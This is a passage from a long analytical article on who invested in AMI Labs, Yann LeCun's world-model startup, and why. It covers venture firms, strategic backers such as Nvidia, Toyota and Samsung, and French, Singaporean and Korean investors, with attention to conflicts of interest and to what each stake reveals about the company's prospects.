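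He meant this as praise, and it is an advantage. Cathay had watched LeBrun hire people, spend investors' money and sell to hospitals, while Greycroft had to form its opinion of him in a few meetings. According to the French Tech Journal's tracker, 85,000 physicians use Nabla, so LeBrun has shown that he can get a cautious profession to use an AI product.

But a pitch makes founders defend their plan in front of people who are free to dislike it, while awkward questions can go unasked in a friendly conversation. By refusing, Cathay would also have disappointed a founder whose other company it had backed, and perhaps lost its place in his next one. Barrier calls world models "a fundamental shift", but he gives no sign of how his firm tested the idea. Cathay can't have learned much about whether JEPA will work from its years with LeBrun at Nabla.

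Nabla gives Cathay a second way to profit, assuming it still owns shares there. Nabla expects first access to AMI's technology, so good work by AMI could raise the value of both investments. The two companies would still have opposite interests when negotiating the price. Suppose Cathay owned 10% of Nabla and 1% of AMI, and AMI charged Nabla €1 million less than the technology was worth. Cathay's share of Nabla's gain would be €100,000, while its share of AMI's loss would be €10,000.

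The percentages are invented, but the conflict exists whenever an investor owns more of the customer than of the supplier. HV, which also invested in Nabla, may face it too. So does LeBrun, who has a senior post at both companies. If AMI's investors get to approve the deal, Settle would be a better person to ask than Barrier, because Greycroft has no known stake in Nabla.

Cathay has not said how much it invested or how large the fund the money came from is. Its stake is good evidence that LeBrun is a capable manager whom an earlier investor was happy to back again, but it offers little evidence about the science.

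### Hiro Capital

Hiro was connected to AMI through LeCun and Meta. Hiro's managing partner, Luke Alvarez, told Tech.eu that Nick Clegg, a general partner at the firm and previously Meta's president of global affairs, is an old friend of LeCun and brought him to Hiro. LeCun joined Hiro's advisory board in December 2025. AMI's chief operating officer, Laurent Solly, who also came from Meta, sits on the same board, according to Hiro. So two of AMI's six founders were advising an investor that co-led their round.

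Alvarez said the relationship gave Hiro "an early heads up" that LeCun was leaving Meta to start a company, and that Hiro immediately wanted to invest and perhaps lead. LeCun's plan to leave became public on 11 November 2025, when the Financial Times reported it. If Hiro heard before then, as "early" implies, it already knew about the company when it appointed him. The appointment may have been partly a way to secure the deal, though Tech.eu wrote that it "appears to be an act of foresight".

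Hiro started in 2018 by backing game studios and esports in Britain and Europe. Alvarez now expects computing to move off screens and into the physical world, with AI following it into manufacturing and logistics, and Hiro's third fund covers robotics, space and defence as well as games. World models fit that plan. "We probably won’t do more of those," Alvarez said of world-model developers like AMI, adding that the firm would look for companies that apply the models instead.

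Of the two co-lead stakes whose cost can be estimated, Hiro's is much larger relative to its owner's resources. AMI takes up a tenth of the planned fund, so its shares would have to rise tenfold to pay back the whole fund by themselves. If AMI fails, the fund's other investments have to make up a 10% loss before the fund makes a profit. Hiro invested the most its own rules allow, which it would be unlikely to do if it didn't believe in the company.

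Hiro can also benefit even if AMI fails. It was still raising the fund, and having co-led Europe's most famous seed round must help it attract investors. Venture firms typically charge around 2% a year on the money they raise, so if AMI helped Hiro bring in an extra €100 million, the firm would earn roughly €2 million a year in fees. LeCun's name also helps Hiro find deals. "We get amazing AI entrepreneurs who want to work with us because of Yann," Alvarez said.

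LeCun's two roles gave him conflicting interests in the price. As AMI's chairman, he wanted investors to pay a lot for its shares, but as Hiro's adviser he should have wanted Hiro to pay little. The announced terms are somewhat reassuring because AMI gave one valuation for the whole round, and Greycroft, which has no known earlier tie to the founders, accepted it too. If every co-lead bought on the same terms, Hiro did not get a discount or pay extra because of its ties to LeCun.

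Hiro has not said whether LeCun receives a fee or a share of its profits. A share would give him a small interest in AMI through Hiro's fund, and the fund's investors would presumably want to know about it.

### Do earlier ties make a stake better evidence?

Cathay, HV and Hiro knew founders before the round, while Greycroft and Bezos Expeditions have no known earlier tie. Those relationships may have given the three firms better information, which would make their investments stronger evidence of the company's merit. But they may also have led the firms to invest regardless of merit, in which case the investments would not be evidence of it at all.

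A small calculation shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose an ordinary investor would back 60% of the companies like AMI that go on to succeed and 30% of those that fail. Learning that it invested then doubles the odds of success. Starting from a one-in-ten chance, or odds of 1 to 9, the five investments would have these effects:

- If all five co-leads judged AMI independently, the odds double five times to 32 to 9, a 78% chance.
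- If Cathay, HV and Hiro would have invested in any case, only Greycroft and Bezos Expeditions count. The odds rise to 4 to 9, a 31% chance.
- If Cathay, HV and Hiro knew so much that each of their decisions quadruples the odds, they rise to 256 to 9, a 97% chance.

These inputs are made up, and all three results are probably too optimistic. The co-leads talked to the same founders and probably knew who else was interested, so nobody's decision was fully independent. AMI also hasn't named the investors who turned it down, and their refusals should lower the odds. But for the same five co-leads, the result can be either 31% or 97%, depending only on how one treats three old relationships.

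The suspicious reading seems closer to the truth about the science. Cathay and HV learned about LeBrun as a manager, and Clegg, a former politician, knew LeCun as a colleague and friend. Investors could learn from such relationships whether a founder is honest or gives up easily, but not whether a system trained on video will learn to plan in a factory, which is the larger risk for AMI. LeCun advised Hiro on AI, so the expert Hiro would normally have consulted about a company like this was the one selling the shares.

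The investors' earlier knowledge of LeBrun is more useful for judging who should run the company. Investors who have had a bad experience with a founder tend not to back that founder again, but Cathay and HV both invested in LeBrun again. This supports Greycroft's good opinion of him, which it formed separately.

The ties also extend beyond the co-leads. According to the French Tech Journal's tracker, LeCun and Pascale Fung both advise Alpha Intelligence Capital, an AI investment firm on AMI's list of long-term backers. People at several smaller funds also knew a founder. Counting each name on that list as an independent endorsement would therefore overstate the support for AMI.

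### LeCun's other funds

LeCun took on more investment work after the round. On Friday 10 July 2026, a new venture firm, Extelligence Invest, named him as one of two "non-managing" general partners. It planned to back young startups in Europe, Asia and North America. LeCun's spokesperson confirmed his involvement to Maya Dharampal-Hornby of the news site Sifted before she published the story. Within about eight hours, LeCun withdrew and the firm cancelled the fund, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s new VC fund lasted eight hours. Then it vanished*.

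Extelligence said it had "recently learned" that LeCun had "existing exclusive relationships with other funds", which it didn't name. One may be Hiro, since *Yann LeCun launched a new VC fund* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) mentions his advisory work there, but neither LeCun nor Extelligence has confirmed this. Alpha Intelligence Capital is another candidate. LeCun's spokesperson offered a simpler explanation, that the firm was one of his many projects. Either way, somebody failed to check his existing commitments before announcing a new one, which is a concern because he chairs a company with more than 60 investors.

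Less than four weeks later, on 5 August, he joined 224 Ventures as a partner. Whatever the exclusive arrangements were, they evidently didn't rule out every other fund. Shaun Johnson, a co-founder of the investment firm AIX Ventures, runs 224. The other new partner is Oriol Vinyals, who until that day was a technical leader of Google's Gemini models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*, put 224's assets at more than $100 million. Its core fund had raised about $30 million of a planned $81 million, with the University of Illinois as its anchor investor.

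224 invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in startups worth less than $100 million, and it doesn't lead rounds. AMI was already far too expensive for the core fund, but the firm has also put more than $60 million into larger AI companies through separate vehicles, so it could buy AMI shares that way.

A conflict over small companies is more likely. 224 is looking for AI researchers who build models cheaply, and it is interested in robotics. Hiro wants to invest in businesses that apply world models to robots. AMI may want to hire the same people, buy their companies or sell them technology. A founder who brings LeCun a promising robotics model is talking to the chairman of a possible buyer, an adviser to one possible investor and a partner in another. The companies could agree in advance that he will stay out of certain decisions, or that AMI gets the first look, but they have not announced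 any such agreement.

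## What do Nvidia, Toyota, Samsung and Korean industry stand to gain?

Unlike the venture firms that led the round, strategic investors buy shares partly for business reasons, such as selling to AMI or buying from it. They may be happy with a very small stake.

A maker of robot arms could buy 0.3% of AMI for about $14 million at the March price. It might then get to test AMI's models a year before its competitors, and it would learn early if they didn't work. If it lends AMI robots and recordings for those tests, the researchers will spend time on its problems, which it couldn't make them do with only 0.3% of the shares. It may also sell AMI some robot arms.

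The company could get most of this from an ordinary contract. But AMI had no product to license in March, so it was selling only shares.

AMI has its own reasons to want industrial shareholders. A model that predicts how a machine will behave needs recordings of real machines, including broken ones, and manufacturers own most of those. Simulations and public data can only partly replace them. In October 2026 AMI scientists released H-JEPA, a stack of world models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below and sets smaller goals for it. The top level might aim for the next corner of a maze while the bottom one works out how to move the robot's legs. With three levels, success in a simulated maze called Visual AntMaze rose from 18% to 73%, The French Tech Journal reported. The system still failed more than a quarter of the time, and AMI needs access to a real assembly line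 to find out whether its models can run one.

AMI's first target customers are companies that run complex systems in manufacturing, cars, aerospace, biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Godfather' Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Secures $1 Billion Investment*. LeCun wants AMI to become "a major supplier of intelligent systems, regardless of the application area". Small stakes suit that plan, because other carmakers would hesitate to hand over their data if Toyota owned a third of AMI.

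### Nvidia

Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI models. AMI will very probably spend part of its billion dollars on them, either directly or by renting them from a cloud company, so some of Nvidia's investment could come back as sales. An example with invented numbers shows how this works:

- Nvidia buys $100 million of shares in an AI lab.
- The lab spends $60 million of that money on Nvidia chips, which cost Nvidia $20 million to make.
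- Nvidia earns $40 million on the chips, so the shares have really cost it $60 million.

Any other investor would have paid the full $100 million. If AMI either becomes worth $50 billion or fails, Nvidia needs a 5.4% chance of success to justify the March price, compared with about 9% without the discount.

Critics call this circular investment. They worry that Nvidia's own money pays for some of the sales that look like independent demand, and that orders would fall if it stopped investing. Oninvest expected those concerns to grow after a deal Nvidia announced on 10 March 2026, the same day as AMI's round.

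The deal was with Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026), Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum, and Thinking Machines agreed to use enough of Nvidia's forthcoming Vera Rubin chips to draw at least one gigawatt of power, about what 750,000 homes need. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) put the hardware purchases at billions of dollars, while The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) put the commitment at tens of billions.

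By September, Nvidia was in talks to invest again. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that Thinking Machines wanted to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor that was briefing its own backers, and the final terms may differ. On those terms, Nvidia would get about 6% of the company for $2.5 billion to $3 billion, more than twice what AMI raised from all its investors together.

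Even $3 billion would cover only 15% of a $20 billion chip order, the low end of "tens of billions". Thinking Machines would have to get the rest from other investors or customers. Nvidia's money makes that easier by keeping the lab in business and reassuring others. If the lab gets the rest, Nvidia could receive several dollars in orders for each dollar it invested.

This explanation fits AMI much less well. AMI announced no chip order with its round, and its entire $1.03 billion would cover about 5% of a $20 billion order. More importantly, the round was oversubscribed, so if Nvidia had stayed out, another investor would probably have taken its place and AMI would have had the same cash to spend on the same chips. Nvidia gets no discount on its shares from sales it would have made anyway.

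AMI's models are also still fairly small. RoboJEPA, the robotics project that the French Tech Journal called AMI's most ambitious public test so far, has predictors with up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The largest LLMs have hundreds of billions or more. AMI isn't a big chip customer yet, but it may become one if larger world models work better.

Nvidia more likely invested to stay close to a field that might one day need a lot of chips. It often buys stakes in AI companies, including an expanded holding in the search company Perplexity, which The Information (2026) reported in August, and a planned $30 billion investment in OpenAI. Even $50 million for AMI would be small by comparison.

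AMI may have wanted Nvidia as a shareholder too. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Deep View that Nvidia increasingly acts as "both capital provider and capacity allocator" to leading AI labs. In other words, Nvidia helps decide who gets its newest chips first when they are scarce. Early access would be valuable to a young lab, although neither company has announced that Nvidia promised it to AMI.

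Nvidia also has to worry about its rival AMD. World Labs, a startup led by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li that builds models of three-dimensional spaces, began adapting its models to AMD's chips in 2025. In September 2026 it agreed to join AMD, with Li as the chipmaker's chief scientist, according to World Labs (2026). Moving software between companies' chips takes work, so whichever chipmaker helps a lab first has an advantage. A small stake gives Nvidia's engineers a reason to help AMI early, though AMI could still choose AMD.

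Nvidia doesn't need to believe in JEPA to gain from investing in AMI. It has its own family of world models, Cosmos, and released a new one in July 2026 while expanding its work with large Japanese companies, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia announces new AI model, expands Japanese partnerships* (2026). In June, the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD both joined a €267 million round for Odyssey, another startup that simulates the physical world, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Nvidia can sell chips to whichever of these companies succeeds, so its investment in AMI is some of the weakest evidence from any of the investors that LeCun's design is the right one.

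### Toyota

AMI's investor list includes Toyota Ventures, Toyota's fund for young companies, but not the carmaker Toyota Motor. The fund has backed more than 80 companies, in fields well beyond cars. One makes equipment for battery factories, another builds satellites, and a third develops rice that can grow without fresh water. The fund's entry for AMI repeats the company's general description of itself and mentions no work with Toyota.

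The fund looks for both profit and usefulness to Toyota, but it believes that "financial returns must precede strategic value", according to Toyota Ventures' *We are Explorers Seeking Disruptors and Innovators*. It can therefore buy shares in a company that no Toyota engineer has asked for, so the stake is weak evidence about Toyota's plans. The fund probably judged AMI much as a venture firm would, and thought the shares might make money.

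Gill Pratt, Toyota's chief scientist, sits on the board of Toyota Ventures and has the expertise to judge AMI's science. He once ran a legged-robot laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he now directs research at the Toyota Research Institute, which works on machine learning and robotics. Few of AMI's investors can call on someone so well qualified. But his view of AMI is unknown, and a board member doesn't necessarily examine each deal.

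Toyota Ventures' stake was probably small. The firm has not published the amount, but its Frontier Fund, the likely source of an AI investment, started with $150 million and later received more. An investment as large as Hiro's would have used 39% of the original fund. An investment of $15 million, a tenth of the original fund, would be more typical and would buy about 0.33% of AMI.

Toyota has other investment vehicles for working closely with companies. In September 2025 it set up Toyota Invention Partners with 100 billion yen (about $670 million) to speed up joint work between Toyota companies and outside partners. It also has an $800 million fund for more mature startups, according to Woven by Toyota's *Toyota Launches Strategic Investment Subsidiary and Woven Capital Fund II* (2025). AMI named neither as an investor.

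Toyota's largest AI commitments come from the carmaker itself. In October 2024 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Toyota and the telecoms company NTT would spend 500 billion yen (then $3.26 billion) on software that anticipates accidents and takes control of the car. The companies wanted a working system by 2028, according to Reuters' *Toyota, NTT to make $3.3 billion R&D investment for AI self-driving* (2024). If Toyota pays half, its share would be more than 100 times the estimated $15 million investment in AMI.

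A world model is supposed to anticipate events such as accidents. A car that can predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds, both if it brakes and if it doesn't, can choose the safer action. If AMI's models became good at this, Toyota could use them alongside the NTT system or to replace part of it. They are not good enough yet. A paper that the French Tech Journal covered in October tested several existing JEPA models on driving, found gaps, and proposed an improvement to address them.

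A contract with Toyota would be much better evidence than the fund's stake. A Toyota division would have to pay from its own budget, hand over driving or factory data, and assign engineers it could use elsewhere. It would also find out whether the models worked. Honda has gone further, with different partners. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI* (2026) reported that Honda joined SoftBank, Sony and NEC in April 2026 in a venture to build a very large model for robots and vehicles, and that Honda would be the first to deploy it, in its autonomous cars.

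Toyota Ventures could still help AMI get such a contract. Carlo Cruz, one of its directors, has the job of making its startups useful to Toyota. He spent years in Toyota's North American factories, first as a paint-shop engineer and later as head of a team that tested new manufacturing technology. He would know the right people at Toyota to contact if AMI wants to test a model on a production line.

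### Samsung

It is unclear which part of Samsung invested. Bloomberg and Asia Business Daily both name Samsung Electronics, but Asia Business Daily cites Bloomberg. Samsung Electronics could have bought the shares directly or through a venture fund, and neither Samsung nor AMI Labs has said which.

The difference matters for the same reason as at Toyota. An investment by Samsung's phone or chip division would suggest that its managers saw a use for AMI's work, while a venture fund could have bought the shares as one of many investments. AMI also listed Samsung separately from its "strategic backers". If the two had already planned a product together, AMI would probably have put Samsung in that group. This is weak evidence that they had no such plan, because AMI also left out CMA CGM's venture arm, even though a shipping company has obvious business reasons to invest.

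Samsung Electronics sells many products that could use a world model, such as robot vacuum cleaners. A better vacuum would predict that pushing a chair will block the doorway, or that a cable will get caught in its brushes. JEPA might suit such a machine because it doesn't predict pixels. That should save computing power, which matters in a cheap appliance with a small chip and a battery.

Samsung may gain more from using AMI's models in its chip factories. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps over several weeks, and a slight change in temperature or gas flow at one step can ruin chips that won't be tested until much later. A model that predicted the effect of each adjustment would let engineers try changes on a computer before risking real wafers. It would have to learn from noisy sensor readings, which are very different from video.

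In early research in this direction, Randall Balestriero, a Brown University professor whom recent papers identify as an AMI researcher, has applied JEPA to financial data, which is also noisy and has shifting patterns. The French Tech Journal saw this as part of an effort to show that one design can work in very different fields. But success with share prices wouldn't prove that the method works in a chip factory, where engineers need to know what will happen if they change a setting. That would require testing in a chip factory, which Samsung could provide.

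Samsung also makes memory chips for AI computers, so it benefits when AI companies buy more hardware of almost any kind. AMI alone is too small to affect those sales much. Samsung has not publicly explained its investment, but the most plausible reason is that it wanted an inexpensive way to learn about technology it might later use.

### SBVA, Coupang and Doosan

SBVA explained its reasons for investing in more detail than the other Asian investors. As a venture firm, it needs AMI's shares to rise, but it also promised to connect AMI with Asian industry. SBVA said having Coupang and Doosan as limited partners in its new fund creates "a collaborative foundation" for bringing new kinds of AI into use.

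Coupang is South Korea's largest online retailer and runs a huge network of warehouses. Doosan is an industrial group that makes power-plant equipment, construction machines and robot arms. Both could use a working world model. Coupang's robots have to pick up millions of different products, including many they have never handled, and AMI hopes to model complex systems such as power plants.

Neither company can have joined just to profit from AMI's shares. If a third of SBVA's €30 million came from the new fund, and Doosan supplied a tenth of that fund's money, Doosan's indirect stake in AMI would be worth €1 million, or less than 0.03% of the company. Even if AMI's value rose tenfold, the gain would hardly matter to a group of Doosan's size. An early introduction to AMI's researchers could be worth more.

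Coupang and Doosan may have joined the fund because of AMI, because they wanted a broad view of new AI companies, or because they trusted SBVA's managers to choose well, so calling them backers of LeCun would overstate what they did.

SBVA said it would support "proof-of-concept (PoC) initiatives with major corporations". A proof of concept is a short trial on one narrow task. Coupang, for instance, might give AMI recordings of warehouse robots picking up parcels, and AMI would train a model to predict which grips will fail. Coupang would then compare the robots' error rate with and without the model. If one robot makes 5,000 picks a day, cutting its failures from 2% to 1% would save workers 50 interruptions a day. Coupang could then decide whether that saving justified the price.

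Such trials cost companies little, and many never lead to a purchase. SBVA didn't name the corporations that would take part, set a date or say who would pay. It also had an interest in making the promise, because a venture firm that can arrange early access to a famous lab is more attractive to corporate limited partners. An unnamed AMI official did tell SBVA that AMI was committed to "building deep partnerships in Korea and across Asia", so the idea was not SBVA's alone.

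SBVA also wants the robotics and manufacturing startups it already owns shares in to adopt AMI's models early and expand abroad with them. If that worked, SBVA would profit from both the supplier and the customers, as Cathay might with AMI and Nabla. But SBVA could encourage its startups to use AMI's models even when a competitor's would suit them better.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, is not on AMI's investor list, though the firm's old name, SoftBank Ventures Asia, can make the investment look like a SoftBank endorsement. SoftBank is developing its own model for machines in the venture with Honda.

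A second Korean venture firm, FuturePlay, joined the round. Its absence from the French Tech Journal's tracker is another sign that the list is incomplete. FuturePlay expects AMI's technology to become important in robotics and autonomous systems, and cited the make-up of the team as a main reason for investing, according to Asia Business Daily's *FuturePlay Invests in AI Luminary Yann LeCun's "AMI Labs"*. FuturePlay did not announce any trials.

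LG, Samsung's main Korean rival in home appliances, is not a known investor in the round, but the French Tech Journal lists Anshul Agarwal, a managing director at LG's venture arm, among the angel investors. He presumably knows what LG would want from a world model, but he appears to have invested his own money.

### Contracts and trials since March

As of early December 2026, AMI has no known contract, trial or joint research project with Nvidia, Toyota, Samsung, SBVA, Coupang or Doosan. The French Tech Journal follows AMI's research, hiring and investors closely, and its 12 October page mentions none. Some trials may be under way in private, since manufacturers often don't want competitors to know what they are testing.

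Nine months of silence is not yet a bad sign, because the period LeCun gave AFP for starting talks with corporate partners runs from September 2026 to March 2027, and any trials would follow those talks. AMI has also made some progress towards trials, since its October research included work with data from real robot arms as well as simulations.

The silence will mean more by late 2027, when the industrial investors will have had over a year to look at AMI's work more closely than most outsiders. If Toyota or Samsung pays for a trial from a factory's budget, that will be much stronger evidence than its share purchase in March. If they all keep their shares but none of them tries the technology, the most likely explanation will be that AMI has nothing they can use yet.

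## Why did investors in France, Singapore and the Gulf join?

A government can profit from investing in a startup even if its shares end up worthless. Suppose AMI employed 50 researchers in Paris who cost €200,000 each a year, and the French state collected 40% of that in taxes and social contributions. The state would receive €4 million a year, or €20 million over five years, which would cover losing all of a €20 million investment. France would also have 50 experienced researchers who could start or join other companies.

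Those benefits are a reason to buy shares only if AMI would otherwise have hired the researchers somewhere else. In December, while LeCun was still talking to investors, Fortune (2025) reported that AMI planned to have its headquarters in Paris. France was therefore likely to get the jobs and taxes whether or not its state bank invested. In Singapore, it is harder to tell whether the office or the money came first.

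### Bpifrance

The French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, own Bpifrance, which lends to French companies and buys shares in them. On the day of the announcement, Bpifrance's chief executive, Nicolas Dufourcq, wrote on X that the bank was proud to be an AMI shareholder, according to Blockchain.News' *Bpifrance Backs AMI* (2026).

Six weeks later, his deputy, Arnaud Caudoux, explained the bank's broader thinking under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2026), he said that Europe relies on American companies for most of its cloud computing, software, data platforms and AI. In cloud computing, the American leaders invest 10 to 100 times as much as European companies, which lets them add services faster and win more customers. Bpifrance doesn't think Europe can win if it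 competes with them directly. Caudoux described AI, by contrast, as an emerging sector where "everything is still open".

The argument that Europe can only compete in markets that nobody dominates applies well to AMI. World models are newer than chatbots, and few industrial customers have chosen a supplier yet.

Bpifrance also expects to make money. It earned a net profit of €501 million in 2025 and has paid its two owners €7 billion since 2013, according to Bpifrance (2026). Most of that can't have come from startups without revenue, but the bank is supposed to earn a return on its investments.

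AMI fits a plan that Bpifrance already had. The bank promised €10 billion for AI by 2029, including money for large rounds by companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products (Bpifrance, 2025). It had already invested in Mistral AI, Poolside and H, three of the best-known AI startups with French roots, so we can learn little about AMI from its investment. Bpifrance also had far fewer companies to choose from than Greycroft or Temasek did, because its mission is to finance French companies.

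The bank has not published the size of its stake. Caudoux said that the bank invested about €550 million directly in young technology companies in 2025. AMI's whole round was 1.6 times that amount, and an investment as large as Hiro's would have equaled 9% of the 2025 total.

Bpifrance probably invested less than that. The French Tech Journal, in its tracker, describes daphni, an early-stage French venture firm, as the "second-largest French institutional investor". If this refers to AMI's round, only one French institution invested more than daphni, most likely Cathay, which co-led the round. Bpifrance would then have invested less than daphni.

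More French public money may have reached AMI indirectly. Bpifrance put €1.8 billion into funds run by other managers in 2025, and some of the French venture firms that invested in AMI may manage part of it. In 2024, Bpifrance also became a limited partner in Alpha Intelligence Capital's second fund. The firm later invested in AMI, and if it used that fund, Bpifrance owns part of AMI both directly and through the fund. LeCun and Fung, who were selling the AMI shares, also advise the firm.

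In June the French government added AMI to the Next40, its annual selection of 40 leading startups. La French Tech's *Promotion 2026 du programme French Tech Next40/120* (2026) calls AMI one of the country's "sovereign pioneers". Paul-François Fournier of Bpifrance, which owns shares in AMI, sat on the six-member committee that selected the companies.

The selection adds little evidence about AMI's prospects. According to Fabrion (2026), the committee worked from a shortlist of 80 companies with the most revenue, funding and new jobs. AMI had no revenue and few employees, so it presumably made the shortlist because it had raised €890 million. Its selection therefore doesn't show that the investors were right to provide that money.

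### A fifth of French venture funding

AMI's round was large enough to change France's national figures. French startups raised €4.57 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2026), and AMI accounted for 19% of it. It also raised about half of all the money that went to French software companies, a category that includes AI. The comparison with the first half of 2025, when startups raised €2.77 billion, depends heavily on this one company:

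- With AMI: €4.57 billion, up 65%
- Without AMI: €3.68 billion, up 33%

One seed round therefore accounted for half of the growth. Ministers and French venture firms had an interest in its success, because a strong national total makes France more attractive to founders and foreign funds.

EY calls the period "a half-year of technological sovereignty", but its total for French venture funding includes all the money that French companies raised, wherever the investors came from. A €50 million investment in AMI from Nvidia would add as much to that total as the same amount from Bpifrance. AMI will also spend some of the money outside France, since it has offices on three continents and needs chips that come mostly from an American company.

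AMI also looks less exceptional beside the rest of Europe. Its round ranks eighth on EY's list of the continent's ten largest in the same six months, behind those of companies such as Isomorphic Labs, a British drug-discovery business that raised €1.8 billion. British startups raised €14.6 billion, more than three times as much as French ones.

### The French families and companies

Four of AMI's French investors manage money for rich business families, and their names are easy to confuse with those of the companies the families control. For example, Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault, which bought AMI shares, belongs to the Dassault family and is the main shareholder of Dassault Aviation, the maker of the Rafale fighter jet. Dassault Aviation itself is not on the investor list, although it has the engineers, factories and data that AMI would need for a trial.

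| Investor | Related businesses | Possible use for a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Groupe industriel Marcel Dassault | Dassault Aviation, Dassault Systèmes | Aircraft maintenance and engineering simulations |
| Association Familiale Mulliez | Auchan, Decathlon, Leroy Merlin | Warehouse robots |
| Artémis (Pinault family) | Kering, Christie's | Little beyond warehouses |
| Aglaé Lab (Arnault family) | LVMH | Warehouses and quality checks in workshops |
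| Xavier Niel | Iliad, owner of Free and Scaleway | Network maintenance |
| Publicis Groupe | Its own advertising and consulting business | Little direct use |
| ZEBOX Ventures | CMA CGM | Ships, port cranes and warehouses |

The Dassault businesses have the clearest use for AMI's technology. Dassault Systèmes sells software that lets engineers design and simulate a product before anyone builds it. A detailed simulation of the air flowing over a wing can take hours. A trained world model might estimate the result in seconds, so an engineer could try hundreds of shapes and run the slow simulation only on the best few. AMI could sell such a tool to Dassault Systèmes, or compete with the company by selling directly to its customers. The Dassault family would own shares in both companies, although its stake in AMI is surely far too small to make up for serious harm to Dassault Systèmes.

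The Mulliez family's retailers, including Decathlon, move huge numbers of goods through warehouses. EY names the investor as Mobilis Family Office, which suggests that the family's investment managers bought the shares and no retailer was involved. Decathlon already uses warehouse robots from the French company Exotec, according to La French Tech. If AMI's models made those robots better at handling unfamiliar objects, Exotec would be the likely customer, and AMI might not need the family to introduce them.

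A family could encourage a company it controls to try AMI's technology, but it has no financial reason to force a bad purchase. Suppose a family owned 60% of a manufacturer and 0.5% of AMI. If the manufacturer paid AMI €10 million too much, the family would lose €6 million through the manufacturer and gain €50,000 through AMI. Other shareholders would also object. A contract between AMI and one of these companies would be good evidence that the company's managers found the technology useful.

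Artémis and Aglaé Lab have less to gain from using AMI's models. The families behind them made most of their fortunes in luxury goods, where the models might sort parcels or spot badly sewn seams, but neither use seems important enough to explain an investment. They more likely invested in the hope that the shares would rise. Like Bezos, they are investing their own wealth and can wait for a return.

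Patriotism may have contributed. President Emmanuel Macron publicly welcomed LeCun's choice of Paris and promised that "we will do everything we can to ensure his success from France", according to *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*. Families with large businesses in France have reason to support a project that the president likes. But the families have not explained their investments, and investors wanted more shares than AMI was selling, so the families may simply have seen a scarce opportunity.

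Xavier Niel invested as an individual, and his telecoms group, Iliad, is not on AMI's list of investors. Iliad owns Scaleway, a cloud company that rents out computing power. AMI will need a lot of computing power and could buy some of it from Scaleway, just as it might buy chips from Nvidia. Niel's stake would help Scaleway win that business only if it gave Scaleway an advantage over larger American competitors. Neither AMI nor Scaleway has announced a contract.

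Publicis is the only operating company among these French investors listed under its own name. It also has the least obvious use for the technology, because advertising involves few robots or machines. But its consulting business helps other companies adopt software, so it might one day help clients use AMI's models.

A personal connection is at least as likely an explanation. Laurent Solly, AMI's chief operating officer, worked for years at TF1 and Meta, which both sell advertising space. Publicis buys advertising space for clients, so he must have dealt with the company often. He probably knew several of the French investors before AMI existed, through that work and his time in politics. He may have brought some of them in, but no published account describes his role in the fundraising.

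CMA CGM, the shipping group behind ZEBOX Ventures, could use a world model in its ports. When a crane lifts a container in gusty wind, the container swings, and the operator has to wait before lowering it. A model that predicted the swing could compare several crane movements and choose the one that sets the container down soonest. A large ship can unload thousands of containers in one stop, so saving a few seconds on each container would add up.

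ZEBOX's stake may still have little to do with cranes. EY also lists CMA CGM, Bpifrance and Temasek among the investors in Pasqal, a French quantum-computing company that raised €170 million in the same half-year. Quantum computers and world models have different purposes and come from different branches of science. Investors who backed both companies were probably looking for ambitious French technology companies in general, and may not have had a firm opinion about LeCun's design.

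### Temasek, Sea and AMI's Singapore office

Temasek, owned by Singapore's finance ministry, invests around the world and is supposed to earn a return. Unlike Bpifrance, it could have put the same money into an American or Chinese lab, so its choice of AMI is more informative. But Temasek had already invested in the American robotics company Field AI, so it didn't choose AMI over every rival.

Temasek also holds large stakes in companies such as Singapore Airlines and the container port operator PSA, which run the kind of complex systems AMI wants to model. An introduction to either could be more valuable to AMI than Temasek's money, which explains why AMI counts Temasek among its strategic backers.

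Sea is a listed company with no duty to serve the state. It owns the online marketplace Shopee, the games company Garena and a financial-services business. Shopee might use world models to help sort parcels, and Garena might use them to make game characters react more sensibly to what players do, but Sea has announced no plan for either.

By the time of the March announcement, AMI had four people in a rented office on Robinson Road in Singapore, according to The Star's *AI ‘godfather’ raises US$1bil for start-up*, and planned to have 20 there within a year. The four were about a third of AMI's staff at the time.

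Temasek and Sea may have invested because AMI Labs planned to open an office in Singapore, or Temasek may have asked for the office in return for its money. *Who's behind AMI Labs*, an article published before the round, already named Singapore as a planned office. The plan was therefore public before the two investments were announced, which favours the first explanation. But LeCun had been talking to investors since at least December, and Temasek might have been among them and asked for an office before the plan became public.

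AMI's ties to researchers in Singapore seem to be a better explanation. Min Lin, who runs the Singapore office, was previously a principal research scientist at Sea, according to the French Tech Journal's tracker. A colleague there, Brian Li, worked on world models at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Good AI researchers are scarce and often don't want to move abroad, so a lab may open an office where the people it wants already live. LeCun praised the local talent and told Singapore's Straits Times, in an interview reprinted by The Star, that AMI had "quite a lot of links in Singapore". Those relationships probably led to both the office and Sea's investment. They explain less about Temasek, which has no known tie to Lin.

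Sea invested in AMI Labs after the company had hired Lin, one of Sea's scientists. Sea had seen Lin's work firsthand and could judge him better than most investors could. A small stake also helps Sea stay in touch with him. Like Cathay's knowledge of LeBrun, Sea's knowledge of Lin is much less useful for judging whether JEPA will work.

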